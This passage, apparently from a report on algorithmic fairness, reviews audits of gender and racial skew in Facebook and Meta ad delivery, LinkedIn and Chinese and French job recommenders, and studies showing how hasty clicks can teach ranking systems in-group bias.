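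Global Witness later placed job ads on Facebook in France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India and South Africa, and again in Britain. *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (Global Witness, 2023) explains that each ad was set to reach the people Facebook considers most likely to click through to a website. Apart from location, the only restriction was that viewers had to be adults. The news site Ekklesia reported averages across the six countries and some of the Dutch figures. *Facebook faces new allegations of gender discrimination* (Duffy and Dotto, CNN, 2023) reported exceptions in India and South Africa.

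| Country | Year published | Job advertised | Who saw the ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2021 | Mechanic | 96% men |
| United Kingdom | 2021 | Nursery nurse | 95% women |
| United Kingdom | 2021 | Pilot | 75% men |
| United Kingdom | 2021 | Psychologist | 77% women |
| Netherlands | 2023 | Receptionist | 97% women |
| Netherlands | 2023 | Chef | 79% men |
| India | 2023 | Psychologist | 39% women |
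| South Africa | 2023 | Pilot | More balanced than elsewhere |
| All six countries | 2023 | Mechanic | 90.9% men |
| All six countries | 2023 | Preschool teacher | 78.6% women |

These tests had fewer controls than the American experiments. Global Witness did not match jobs by qualifications, so the results can't distinguish bias in the model from real differences in training or interest. But they count against a purely economic explanation. If ads skewed only because women cost more to reach, ads for mechanics and nursery nurses would both go mostly to men. The Indian result shows that ads for the same occupation can skew in opposite directions in different countries, perhaps because the model had learned from different local habits.

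When Global Witness asked for comment in 2023, Meta replied that it did not allow advertisers to target job ads by gender. That rule limits employers' choices, but Global Witness had not chosen a gender. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later accepted the research as grounds for presuming indirect discrimination, according to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira.

### Education, race and age in later audits

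The pairing method also works for race. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) applied it to college ads that they ran on Meta between April 2023 and April 2024. Black students make up 25% of students at American for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. The researchers matched three for-profit colleges with three public ones that also offered online degrees and admitted at least about half of their applicants. They built each audience from 15,000 white and 15,000 Black voters in North Carolina, and repeated every test with the locations reversed so that they would not mistake a regional preference for a racial one.

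The first ads showed only a campus or a logo. In all six tests, Black people made up a larger share of the audience for the for-profit college than for the public one, and the difference was significant in five. The researchers then used pictures from the colleges' own advertising, where for-profit colleges more often showed Black faces and public colleges more often showed white ones. With these pictures, the skew grew and was significant for all three pairs of colleges. For Strayer University and Colorado State University, for example, it was 7 percentage points in one test with neutral pictures and 11 in one with realistic pictures.

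In another set of tests, the researchers chose private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their recruitment or marketing. Black users made up 52% of the audience for DeVry University's ad and 44% of the audience for Colorado State's. Here the possible harm comes from seeing an ad too often. Studies cited by Imana and colleagues found that students at for-profit colleges default on loans more often and earn less than comparable students elsewhere.

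A newer audit suggests that predictions still skew Meta's ads by race, but gives less support for a continuing skew by sex. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested six ads, two for universities and one each for a hair product, golf, insurance, and financial services. They estimated the make-up of the people eligible to see each ad. Without Meta's correction for skew, the audience's racial make-up differed from that estimate by more than 10 percentage points in all 18 tests. The split between men and women was within 5 points of the estimate in 15 of the 18.

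The small differences by sex are surprising, because the researchers had expected the hair ad to go mainly to women and the golf ad mainly to men. Meta may have changed its system since the bodybuilding and cosmetics tests, or the newer pictures may have given weaker cues. None of the six ads offered a job, but the researchers labelled the hair ad as an employment ad, which activates Meta's correction. Its audience was still 55% to 60% Black, compared with 60% to 65% without the label. Global Witness's results from 2021 and 2023 are more direct evidence of sex skew in real job ads on Facebook than this audit is.

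Errors in inferring race can also make an audit understate a skew or miss it, as *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Heidemann, 2024) showed. Suppose one ad's audience is 60% Black and another's is 40%, but the auditor misclassifies one in ten Black people and one in ten others. The auditor would record 58% and 42%, so a gap of 20 points would look like 16. In a small test, that reduction could make a real difference statistically insignificant.

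The evidence on age is much weaker. The American group Real Women in Trucking has accused Meta of steering job ads away from people because of their age as well as their sex. Its lawyers at Gupta Wessler say that their complaint to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission relies on Meta's own data about many job ads. This is only one side's account, and the lawyers' summary does not describe a controlled test. The complaint that Global Witness helped bring to the Dutch human rights institute in 2023 included a request to examine age, but the strong indications that Prakken d'Oliveira cited concerned gender.

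Two studies from 2026 suggest that predicted interest still matters for other kinds of ads. Bär and colleagues examined European election ads and found that in Sweden, 71% of the people who saw far-right parties' ads were men, while 56% of those who saw far-left parties' ads were women. A higher price for reaching women would not by itself push the two groups of ads in opposite directions. The parties ran these campaigns for their own purposes, so differences in the ads' content and in the ages they targeted may explain part of the gap.

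The other study shows that which sex appears more interested depends on the action the platform is trying to predict. In the first of the two Google campaigns that Corpus and Koenecke compared, which sought clicks, men clicked more often than women. In the second, which sought people who would use the website's resources, women were slightly more likely than men to do so after seeing an ad. Accurate predictions would therefore have favoured women in the second campaign, but Google's ad delivery did not consistently favour them.

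## How job boards learn from applicants and recruiters

Job boards serve people who are looking for work, and they have far more evidence about who might suit a vacancy than social networks, which show job ads to people who came for something else. Since a match needs the applicant and the recruiter to agree, boards learn from what both do. If equally able men and women differ in how readily they apply, or if recruiters respond to them differently, a ranking based on those actions can give them unequal chances.

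### Text, applications and recruiters' reactions

In *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, the economists Zhang and Kuhn (2025) group the methods that boards use by the information they need. When a woman first joins a board, she has not clicked on anything and no recruiter has seen her profile, so the board can only compare the text of her profile with other text. It might check whether her degree meets an advert's requirements, or use language software to score how closely her experience resembles the job description. It can also look for members with similar profiles and recommend the jobs they applied for.

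Once a jobseeker starts applying, the board can learn from her choices. If she applies for a logistics job, it can suggest vacancies with similar wording. It can also look up who else applied for that job and recommend the other jobs they applied for. This second technique, which Amazon also uses to recommend products, doesn't require analysing the adverts.

The board can also learn from recruiters. If several recruiters open or download an applicant's profile, the board can show her their vacancies or similar ones. Online shops have little use for this kind of evidence, because sellers don't usually choose their buyers.

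To train a model on these records, engineers have to decide which past cases count as successes. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes LinkedIn's choices. For job recommendations, an application counts as a success, and skipping or dismissing a job counts as a failure. When LinkedIn suggests candidates to recruiters, it also predicts whether each candidate will answer a message, and learns from cases where the candidate didn't reply. According to *Talent Search and Recommendation Systems at LinkedIn*, one measure that engineers used in place of job offers was the chance that a candidate receives a message and answers it positively.

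The Japanese job service Wantedly Visit used a simple version of this idea, which Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026), in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, set out as a formula:

chance of a match = chance that the recruiter writes × chance that the candidate replies.

A candidate with a 50% chance of getting a message and a 20% chance of replying scores the same as one with a 20% chance of getting a message and a 50% chance of replying. Someone whom recruiters are likely to message can therefore rank low because she seldom replies.

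Ranking by this formula produced many matches, but it concentrated recruiters' attention on people who were already doing well. Members with few recent matches were much more likely to stop using the site, which also hurts the company. For four weeks in late 2025, Wantedly tested a ranking that favoured promising candidates who had received fewer than three recent messages. The odds that a member would leave were about 4% lower, but a difference of that size could easily have been chance. The aim was to keep members, not to treat groups equally, but the case shows that the number of matches is an imperfect measure even of the company's own interests.

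### How LinkedIn's ranking came to favour men

LinkedIn's matching system ranked candidates partly by how likely they were to apply for a job or answer a recruiter. MIT Technology Review reported that the system ended up referring more men than women for open roles because men often pursued new opportunities more aggressively. Men were more likely to apply for jobs that required more experience than they had, while women tended to apply when they met the requirements. Men also listed more skills they had little proficiency in, and often engaged more actively with recruiters.

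These habits were enough to produce the skew, even though LinkedIn had left sex out of the data. John Jersin, the former LinkedIn executive who led the team that found the problem, said the site might recommend more senior jobs to one group than to another with the same qualifications. In 2018 LinkedIn added a second algorithm to make the results more representative. The article gives no figure for the size of the skew.

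LinkedIn published figures on how men and women used its site to look for jobs in 2018, when it had about 610 million members. The World Economic Forum's *This is the strange paradox that stops women from applying for jobs* summarises them. Men and women viewed about the same number of jobs, but women were 16% less likely to apply for a job they had viewed. When women did apply, they were 16% more likely than men to be hired.

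These two differences almost cancel out. Multiplying 0.84 by 1.16 gives 0.97, so women were hired about 97% as often as men per job viewed. A system that counts applications would rate women as 16% less promising than men, while one that counts hires would rate them as 3% less promising.

Women may have applied less because they doubted their chances, or because they were choosier about which jobs were worth the effort. Their higher hiring rate fits both explanations, since people who apply only for jobs that suit them well should succeed more often. LinkedIn's averages also don't compare men and women with equal qualifications.

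Other evidence suggests that self-doubt affects who applies. Katherine Coffman of Harvard Business School found that talented women were more likely than men to hold back from applying, particularly for advanced and well-paid jobs, because they worried they weren't qualified. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why clear job descriptions matter for gender equality* (2024), clearer requirements drew more women to apply. An employer that writes a vague advert may therefore widen the gap between men and women in the board's data. A popular claim about Hewlett-Packard, that women apply only when they meet every requirement, is much weaker evidence. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, points out that it is not based on quantitative data.

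### From a gap in applications to a gap in ranking

A small difference in how often people apply can become a large difference in who appears at the top of a list. Suppose equal numbers of men and women are equally qualified for a job. Of those shown the advert, 50% of men and 42% of women apply, so the women's rate is 16% lower. Employers reply to 10% of applications from either group. A board that ranks people by the chance that they will apply and get a reply gives men an average score of 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.050, and women an average of 0.42 × 0.10 = 0.042.

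Individuals differ, so suppose that the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 0.01. A person then needs a score of about 0.060 to be in the top tenth of the whole list. About 16% of the men reach it, but fewer than 4% of the women, so women make up only about 19% of the top tenth. If a recruiter reads only the top tenth, a man is over four times as likely to be seen as an equally qualified woman.

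The result depends on the spread. With a standard deviation of 0.02, women would make up about a third of the top tenth. The result also depends on how often employers reply to women's applications. Throughout the table below, men's applications get a reply 10% of the time and the standard deviation is 0.01.

| Replies to women's applications | Average score, men | Average score, women | Women in the top tenth |
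|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.050 | 0.042 | 19% |
| 11.6% | 0.050 | 0.049 | 44% |
| 11.9% | 0.050 | 0.050 | 50% |

The middle row shows what would happen if women had the same advantage in replies that LinkedIn found in hiring. At about 12%, the gap disappears. But a board that ranked people by predicted applications alone would still put men ahead, by 0.50 to 0.42. Two boards with identical data could treat the same women differently only because their engineers chose different objectives.

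LinkedIn has used an objective that mixes the two. *InstaJob*, a feature that notifies members about new vacancies, predicted a value that *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* sets out. The value was 0 if the member did not apply and 1 if the member applied and a recruiter took an interest. An application that no recruiter noticed earned a fraction, α, whose size LinkedIn keeps secret. The expected score can be written as:

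score = α × chance of applying + (1 − α) × chance of applying and attracting a recruiter.

If α is 0.2 and recruiters respond to women's applications just often enough to close the gap in the last row of the table, men score 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.050 = 0.140 and women score 0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.050 = 0.124. The gap returns because unsuccessful applications receive partial credit.

LinkedIn's researchers audited an early version of InstaJob, which the company never used widely and has since retired, and found the opposite bias from the one Jersin described. The model underestimated men: among men and women with the same predicted score, men had higher actual scores on average. Correcting the error would have sent 22% fewer notifications to women and 17% more to men, while raising the total value of the objective by less than 1%.

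The audit and Jersin's account can both be right, because they use different standards. The researchers defined "qualified" by the model's objective, so a woman who is less likely to apply counts as less qualified, however well she could do the job. A model can predict applications perfectly and still rank able but cautious people at the bottom. The researchers treated such caution as a human bias rather than an algorithmic one, and suggested reducing it with messages telling job seekers how they compare with other applicants. They left the choice of objective outside the scope of their audit.

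At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters search a database of CVs and write to suitable people. The company trained a recommender on whether those people responded positively or negatively. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examined its suggestions for 58,765 vacancies between 2023 and 2025. The recommender suggested women at about 0.64 times the rate for men, or 0.70 times counting only the top of each list. When recruiters ignored the suggestions and searched for themselves, they contacted women at 0.81 times the rate for men.

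These ratios compare everyone whose CV was available, including people unsuited to the job, so the mix of vacancies may account for part of the gap. Recruiters also decided when to ignore the recommendations, and may have done so for particular kinds of job. The ratios don't explain why the system favoured men. Kaya and Bogers suggest that it may have learned from data collected when recruiters could still see candidates' names and photographs. If so, the recruiters' past choices would matter more than any difference in how men and women reply.

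### Matched profiles on four Chinese job boards

Zhang and Kuhn tested job boards from the outside by creating 2,240 fictitious job seekers on China's four largest boards, which together have more than 100 million active job seekers a month. The profiles came in pairs that were identical except for the person's declared sex, which all four boards required, and a name to match. They covered 35 types of job on each board, four cities, and both younger and older workers. Each fictitious job seeker had a job and was looking for another of the same kind in the same city.

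The order of events let the researchers separate the possible causes. They published both profiles in a pair at the same moment and immediately recorded the jobs that each board recommended, when it had only the profiles to base its recommendations on. Two weeks later, after recruiters had had time to find the profiles, the researchers recorded the top ten recommendations again before applying for any jobs. They then used each profile to apply for all ten of its recommended jobs and refreshed the page to see what the board recommended in response. They repeated this routine twice more at two-week intervals, finishing the study in April 2021.

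In total, 87.6% of the adverts shown to one member of a pair were also shown to the other. The remaining adverts differed, as the table shows, but there were so few that the overall gaps were small.

| Women's recommendations compared with men's | All adverts | Adverts that only one of the pair saw |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised pay | 0.2% lower | 1.5% lower |
| Experience requested | 0.9% less | 7.2% less |
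| Stereotypically female wording | 0.07 standard deviations more | 0.58 standard deviations more |
| Stereotypically male wording | 0.02 standard deviations less | 0.13 standard deviations less |

Zhang and Kuhn scored the 172 most common words and phrases in the adverts using published word lists, surveys in the United States and China, and ChatGPT. Adverts that only the women saw were more likely to ask for patience and care, mention the applicant's face or figure, and offer flexible hours or maternity leave. Adverts that only the men saw were more likely to mention leadership, night work and pressure.

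Nearly all of the overall gap was present in the first recommendations, before any activity by the profiles or recruiters. At that stage, the differences in experience, employer size and wording were statistically significant, but the difference in pay was not. Since only sex and name differed within a pair, the boards must have been using one of them. Zhang and Kuhn think it was the declared sex, because a board has little reason to guess sex from a name when its own form already records it. Chinese law did not explicitly prohibit using declared sex in this way. The main cause of the gaps was therefore much more direct than at LinkedIn, which had left sex out of its system.

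User behaviour added little to the differences in recommendations. During the two weeks in which only recruiters could act, the proportion of adverts unique to each member of a pair rose from 9.7% to 12.2%. The more often recruiters viewed a pair's profiles, the more the pair's recommendations later differed. This suggests that the boards were learning from recruiters, although differences between job markets could explain some of the link. One list could differ from the other without being worse, and the gaps in pay, experience and employer size did not grow significantly.

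The exception was stereotypically female wording, where the gap widened from just over 0.04 standard deviations to just over 0.10 by the end. The profiles may have contributed to this by continually applying for whatever the boards recommended, but the evidence is weak. When Zhang and Kuhn compared only the lists recorded seconds before and after each round of applications, which left recruiters no time to react, they found no significant growth in the gap. Their 2024 version of *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems* reported essentially no evidence that applying widened the gaps.

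### What the matched profiles leave out

The theory drawn from LinkedIn's experience is that men and women behave differently and the system rewards the behaviour more common among men. Zhang and Kuhn made every profile behave the same way. The female profiles applied for all ten jobs at the top of the list, just as the male ones did, so no board could penalise them for being cautious. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of declared sex, but it means the small effect of behaviour in China is not evidence that real differences in behaviour have little effect.

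Past behaviour may also have shaped the text matching from the start. Suppose a board trains its matching software on several years of applications, in which women more often chose jobs with flexible hours. The software may learn to match profiles marked "female" with adverts that mention flexible hours. A woman who joins today would then see more of those adverts before she had clicked on anything. Zhang and Kuhn classify this as text matching, because the new member's own actions played no part, and they note that their study design can't detect how a board trained its software. Declared sex could therefore produce the gap because the software learned from other people's past applications to treat it as relevant.

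The small gaps also reflect only a narrow kind of steering. Both members of a pair had asked for the same occupation in the same industry, so the test would not show whether a board steers undecided women towards office work and men towards engineering. The fictitious job seekers also never followed the list of similar jobs that all four boards show immediately after someone applies, although three boards let the user apply for the whole list at once.

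The test covered only the jobs shown to workers, whereas LinkedIn's system had favoured men when showing workers to recruiters. In China, the jobs workers see may matter more, because about 82% of the CVs that employers downloaded from one of the boards in 2018 came from people who had applied. The rest came from employers' own searches.

### A French recommender that was not given sex

In *Fairness in job recommendations*, Bied, Gaillac and colleagues (2023) audited a recommender that they had developed with the French public employment service. They trained it on about 242,000 past hires in one region. The audit used the records of real job seekers, and the recommender had no field for sex. The service was not using this system to advise job seekers, so the results describe what the system would have recommended.

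The study covered everyone registered in one week of 2022, about 359,000 people, and used the first job on each person's list. The jobs recommended to women paid 2.3% less than those recommended to men and offered 2.9 fewer hours a week. They were also far less likely to be in occupations where women made up less than a fifth of job seekers.

Much of the difference between the jobs recommended to men and women reflected what they had asked for. Between men and women with similar qualifications and search criteria, such as desired pay, occupation and hours, the pay gap fell to about 0.4% and the gap in hours to 0.4 a week. Both gaps were still statistically significant, and the jobs recommended to women fitted their own criteria slightly less well. Other details in the profiles, such as the number of children or past unemployment, may explain the remaining gaps.

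Although sex was left out, a separate model could still predict a job seeker's sex correctly about 88% of the time from details such as education, occupation and desired pay. The adjusted figures treat the lower pay that some women ask for as a legitimate preference. If women ask for less because they expect employers to offer them less, the adjustment hides part of the unfairness that an audit might be meant to find.

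Bied and colleagues then compared the recommendations with what job seekers and employers had done. They looked at people who had found jobs and again adjusted for qualifications and search criteria.

| Gap between women and men | In real behaviour | In recommendations to the same people |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, compared with hires | 1.0% lower | 0.5% lower |
| Jobs in male-dominated occupations, compared with hires | 14.1 points lower | 5.8 points lower |
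| Pay, compared with applications | 1.2% lower | 1.1% lower |
| Jobs in male-dominated occupations, compared with applications | 14.2 points lower | 6.7 points lower |

The differences in pay between the two columns are not statistically significant, but the recommendations were clearly less segregated by occupation than real hires and applications. The system was also slightly better at predicting women's hires. The job a woman eventually got was among its top 20 suggestions 36.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for men. An experimental version trained to hide sex narrowed the gaps further but was slightly less accurate.

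These results count against the idea that learning from behaviour must make inequality worse. But matching the existing labour market is a low standard, since recruiters' prejudice and applicants' doubts have already helped to shape it. The researchers explain how in a short model. The chance of seeing a hire in the records is the chance that the person applies, multiplied by the chance that the application succeeds. As in the researchers' later model of job applications, the threshold for applying rises as the chance of success falls, but here it depends on the chance that the person expects. The job's advantage over her present situation has to be greater than

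cost of applying ÷ the chance of success she expects.

If applying for a job takes a woman one unit of effort and she thinks she has a 10% chance of getting it, the job has to be 10 units better than what she has now to be worth applying for. If she thinks her chance is only 8%, it has to be 12.5 units better. A woman who underestimates her chances will therefore pass over jobs that an equally able but more confident man applies for. Bied and colleagues confirmed in later field experiments that job seekers consider their chance of being hired when deciding whether to apply.

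Training on hires does not remove the effect of caution about applying. If employers treat all applications equally but women apply less often than men, a smaller share of the women who see an advert will be hired, and a model that predicts hires will score women lower. To measure the harm, an auditor would need to know how the women who held back would have fared, but the records contain outcomes only for those who applied.

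## Why quick clicks teach more prejudice than considered choices

People usually think before they apply for a job, but they give much less thought to clicking on a post, scrolling past it or opening a stranger's profile. A system that learns from these quick actions can pick up prejudices that the same people would reject if they stopped to think.

### What people choose and what they want

Systems that learn from behavioural data generally treat what people choose as what they want. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, state the assumption precisely. They define a person's error as

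error = what the person chooses − what the person would choose after careful thought.

They argue that recommender systems rely on the assumption that this error averages out to zero among similar people making similar choices. If people sometimes click on jobs they don't want and sometimes miss jobs they do, with no pattern to the mistakes, a large number of clicks will still show what they prefer. The assumption fails when the mistakes are mostly in one direction.

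Poor self-control produces mistakes of that kind. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) imagine a "smart pantry" that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos, so he buys only small bags. The pantry correctly predicts that he would eat more, orders bigger bags, and leaves him worse off. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a formal model to show that a platform can keep raising engagement while its users get less and less out of it, until they abruptly quit.

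Prejudice can also push choices in one direction. Psychologists have found that people tend to favour members of their own group, and that they do so more when they act automatically. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, built this into a model of clicking:

chance of a click = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−u × (1 − b × g))).

Here u is how useful the user would find the item on reflection. The variable g is 0 if the item comes from someone in the user's own group and 1 if it comes from someone outside it (the "out-group"). The bias b is larger when people choose fast, but it may be above zero even when they choose slowly.

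A user has a 73% chance of clicking an item with a usefulness of 1 if it comes from the user's own group. If it comes from the out-group, and b is 0.1 for slow choices and 0.4 for fast ones, the chance falls to 71% when the user takes time and 65% when the user hurries. The item is equally useful in all three cases, but a system that ranks by clicks will place the out-group version lower, and lowest if it learned from hurried users.

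The formula has a flaw. When people click on an item less than half the time, u is negative, so the bias term makes them more likely to click on out-group items. People click on most ads and posts far less often than that. Subtracting a fixed penalty from the usefulness of out-group items would express the same idea without this problem.

### How averaging enlarges a small bias

To predict clicks on a new item, a platform uses roughly the average click rate of similar past items, and this averaging can make a small bias matter more.

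Suppose recruiters click on 51% of the profiles of people from their own group and 50% of the others. Differences between profiles that the system records, such as years of experience, make click rates vary with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Differences it doesn't record, such as how well the candidate describes a difficult project, add variation with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

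If we pick one own-group profile and one out-group profile at random, the difference between their true click rates averages 0.01, with a standard deviation of √(2 × (0.01² + 0.05²)), or about 0.072. The own-group profile has the higher true rate only 56% of the time. The system's predictions leave out the unrecorded details, so the difference between the predicted rates has a smaller standard deviation of √(2 × 0.01²), or about 0.014. The average difference is still 0.01, but the own-group profile has the higher predicted rate 76% of the time.

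Out-group candidates with excellent profiles lose the most, because the system doesn't record what made recruiters click on them. If it recorded only a candidate's group, it would favour the own-group profile every time. Recording more detail would bring the figure back towards 56%.

Averaging also spreads bias from one user to another. A recruiter who has no preference between groups may still get a list ordered by what other recruiters clicked on.

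Agan and colleagues add that a bias too small to detect in people's choices can show up clearly in a model's predictions. In their simulation with 50 items, the average p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance) was 0.42 for the clicks and 0.09 for the predictions. The lower p-value makes bias look easier to detect than it is, because a model also learns accidental differences. With 25 items in each group and the variation above, chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.014 even if nobody were biased, and the model would apply that gap to every item. A clear gap in the predictions therefore shows that the model treats the groups differently, but is much weaker evidence that the people it learned from do.

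### Choosing films in a hurry

Agan and colleagues tested whether haste increases bias by asking Americans to choose four films from a list of 42, each recommended by a stranger. Participants saw three films at a time and received a link to watch one of their choices. The reviews were real, but the researchers attached names at random, such as Jamal F. or Meredith H., to suggest the reviewer's race and sex. They counted a recommendation as own-group if the name matched the participant's race or sex.

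The researchers told a random group of participants that they had five minutes, which was "not much time", and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. They told the rest that they had 15 minutes, which was plenty.

In the first experiment, with 981 people, rushed participants chose films recommended by someone outside their group about 17% of the time. They were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if someone from their own group recommended it. Among unrushed participants, this gap was 1.4 or 0.9 points, depending on the estimate, and neither figure was significant at the 5% level. Rushing widened the gap by about two points, and this effect was significant.

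The researchers then trained one model on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones, and had both rank films for the same people, whose choices neither model had seen. The model trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations an average of 2.7 places higher than out-group ones, while the other ranked them about one place higher.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, did not repeat the result for people's own choices. The own-group gap was 0.5 points for rushed participants and 0.8 for unrushed ones. Neither gap was statistically significant, although gaps of more than two points remained possible. The models trained on these choices still favoured own-group recommendations, by 3.3 places after rushed choices and 1.9 after unrushed ones. Agan and colleagues interpret this as an algorithm showing a bias that is hard to see in people. But if rushing made these men no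 more biased, the extra bias in the rushed model may come from a chance pattern in its training data.

The time pressure may also have been too mild. In the first experiment, rushed participants took 3.8 minutes on average, and unrushed ones took only 5.7 of the 15 minutes they were allowed. Agan's 2025 registration of a follow-up, also titled *Automating Automaticity*, describes a larger test with 3,200 white men. Half of them take part in a version that gives rushed participants a one-minute limit. The researchers write in the registration that they don't know how fast people have to go before they choose automatically.

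A third experiment found that a biased ranking made people's choices more biased. Another 757 white men chose films in a hurry. The own-group gap in their choices was about one point when the films were in random order, and about four when the model trained on rushed choices set the order.

### Two rankings on Facebook

Agan and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in two Facebook systems. News Feed orders posts, including those from a user's friends, and learns from actions such as likes and comments. People You May Know suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 people, users said they thought more carefully about adding a friend than about reacting to a post, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations on an index combining several questions. If people show more bias when they act with less thought, News Feed should be more biased than People You May Know.

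In 2020 the researchers held video calls with Facebook users, who shared their screens and went through the first 60 posts in their feeds. For each post by a person, the user rated how much they wanted to see it, from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"), and an interviewer noted the poster's apparent race. Many users then went through their first 60 friend suggestions and rated how familiar each person was. In India the researchers did the same with religion, comparing Hindus and Muslims.

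The table shows how much higher Facebook ranked people from the user's own group when the user's rating was the same.

| System | Users | Posts or suggestions | Own-group advantage | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Feed, US | 662 | 28,747 | 1.2 places | 0.8 to 1.6 |
| Friend suggestions, US | 436 | 25,593 | −0.2 places | −0.7 to 0.2 |
| News Feed, India | 183 | 7,864 | 1.1 places | 0.3 to 1.9 |
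| Friend suggestions, India | 172 | 10,880 | 0.2 places | −0.5 to 0.8 |

A difference of one place in 60 is small, but the effect of users' stated interest was also small. In the US, a rise of one standard deviation in stated interest moved a post up by 1.7 places, and sharing the user's race had an effect about 70% as large. About 18% of the posts appeared in the first ten, and posts by people of the user's race were 2.2 percentage points more likely to do so. In India, posts by people of the user's religion were not significantly more likely to appear in the first ten.

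The users themselves had rated posts from the two groups almost equally. Agan and colleagues conclude that an algorithm can become biased by learning from the quick decisions of people who have no conscious bias.

The contrast between the two systems is less certain than the table suggests. The American users were 27 years old on average, and about two-thirds were women. When the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the US population, the advantage in News Feed stayed at 1.2 places. For friend suggestions it rose to about 0.4 places, but the estimate was uncertain and the true figure could be as high as 1.2.

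### Polite answers and other explanations

The users may have told the interviewers what they thought they should say. If white users secretly cared less about their Black friends' posts, News Feed would have reflected their real preferences and their ratings would not have. Agan and colleagues reply that users didn't know the study was about race, and that none of the 50 people they asked guessed that it was. To hide a preference, users would also have had to keep a running count of their ratings for each group.

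That is a good argument against deliberate pretence, but someone who is politely generous about each Black friend's post out of habit doesn't need to keep a running count. Still, it would be a coincidence if, in both countries, such politeness almost exactly cancelled out a real difference in interest.

The researchers also argue that politeness should have distorted the ratings of suggested friends, where they found no bias. This argument is weaker, because they asked users how familiar each person was, not how much they wanted that person as a friend. Users have little reason to be polite about whether they recognise someone. For the same reason, the finding of no bias applies to people who are equally familiar, who may not be equally welcome as friends.

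The two systems differ in more than how carefully people use them. News Feed may favour a user's closest friends, who may more often be of the same race. Agan and colleagues found a similar gap after excluding family members, but differences in closeness among the remaining friends could still explain some of it. The audit also covered only the order of the first 60 items, so it could not detect bias in how Facebook chose them. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of automatic behaviour as cleanly as the laboratory experiment does.

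One more piece of evidence concerns what users actually did. People from the user's own group had written 45% of the posts that users most wanted to see, 51% of the first ten in the feed, and 60% of those that users had recently liked, reacted to or commented on. This rise may not show a bias growing at each step, because the first two percentages appear to count companies' posts in the total. Among posts by people, own-group members wrote 60% of all those recorded and about 63% of those in the first ten. By that measure, users were no more likely to respond to their own group than the make-up of their feeds would predict. There is therefore fairly good evidence that News Feed favours a user's own group, but only weak evidence that it learned to do so from hasty clicks.

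The psychology behind the model is also less settled than a simple division between fast and slow thinking implies. Melnikoff (2025) reports experiments in which people's automatic evaluations drew on a mental model of how things work, a kind of reasoning that many researchers had linked only to deliberate judgement. Quick choices may therefore involve some reasoning too.

### Working back from behaviour to wants

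Kleinberg and colleagues use the term "inversion problem" for any case in which a system's designers care about a state of mind, such as a preference or an expert's judgement, but have data only on behaviour. They compare it to sonar, where a submarine's crew records how long sound takes to return and needs the physics of sound in water to turn that time into a distance. Designers who want to know what people prefer similarly need a theory of how preferences turn into clicks. More clicks alone won't help, because they only let the system predict biased behaviour more accurately.

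The same problem affects systems that copy experts. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start. A model trained on their diagnoses also learns from those they made when tired, and designers rarely record how long the doctor had been working. The researchers list CV screening among the tasks with this problem. A recruiter's decision is recorded in the same way whether she reads a profile carefully or skims it as her hundredth of the day.

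One remedy is to ask people what they want. Surveys are too expensive to cover every item, but Agan and colleagues suggest using a small one to learn which kinds of content people click on more, or less, than their stated interest would predict. The platform can then correct the ranking for all content of those kinds. The correction doesn't require data on anyone's race, as long as the platform's other data reflect the bias.

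Meta already uses surveys in a similar way, though its stated aim is better recommendations rather than less prejudice. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen viewers how well a video matched their interests. Only 48.3% of the videos that its older rules identified as matching a viewer's interests did so. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test with more than 10 million users, the new ranking increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%. Meta gave no separate results for different groups of users or creators.

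A platform can also compare actions that take different amounts of thought. Suppose psychologists rate how automatic each action is, giving pausing over a post an 8 and commenting on it a 4, and the own-group gap is six points for pauses and four for comments. If the relationship is a straight line, a fully considered choice, rated 0, would have a gap of two points. But if the relationship flattens out below 4, the gap would stay near four points, and if it steepens, the gap could fall to zero. The platform can't tell from its data which is right, because no recorded action is fully considered. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that this is why designers need mathematical models from psychology, most of which do not yet exist.

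Giving more weight to slower actions would be simpler. LinkedIn's job search model, for example, gives clicks and applications equal weight in training, although applying presumably takes more thought. But putting extra weight on applications would not remove skews that come from considered choices, possibly including women's greater caution about applying.

Other evidence favours learning from behaviour. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 people to choose between pairs of lotteries and then to write instructions for an AI system that would choose for them. Given a person's 13 earlier choices, the AI correctly predicted 74% of that person's later ones. Given the written instructions, it predicted 71%, which it could match using only two earlier choices. People evidently found it hard to put their preferences into words. But the study measured accuracy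 against people's later choices, so reproducing a bias present in both sets of choices would have counted as accurate. Agan and colleagues and Meta also asked people only to rate single posts, which is easier than writing general instructions.

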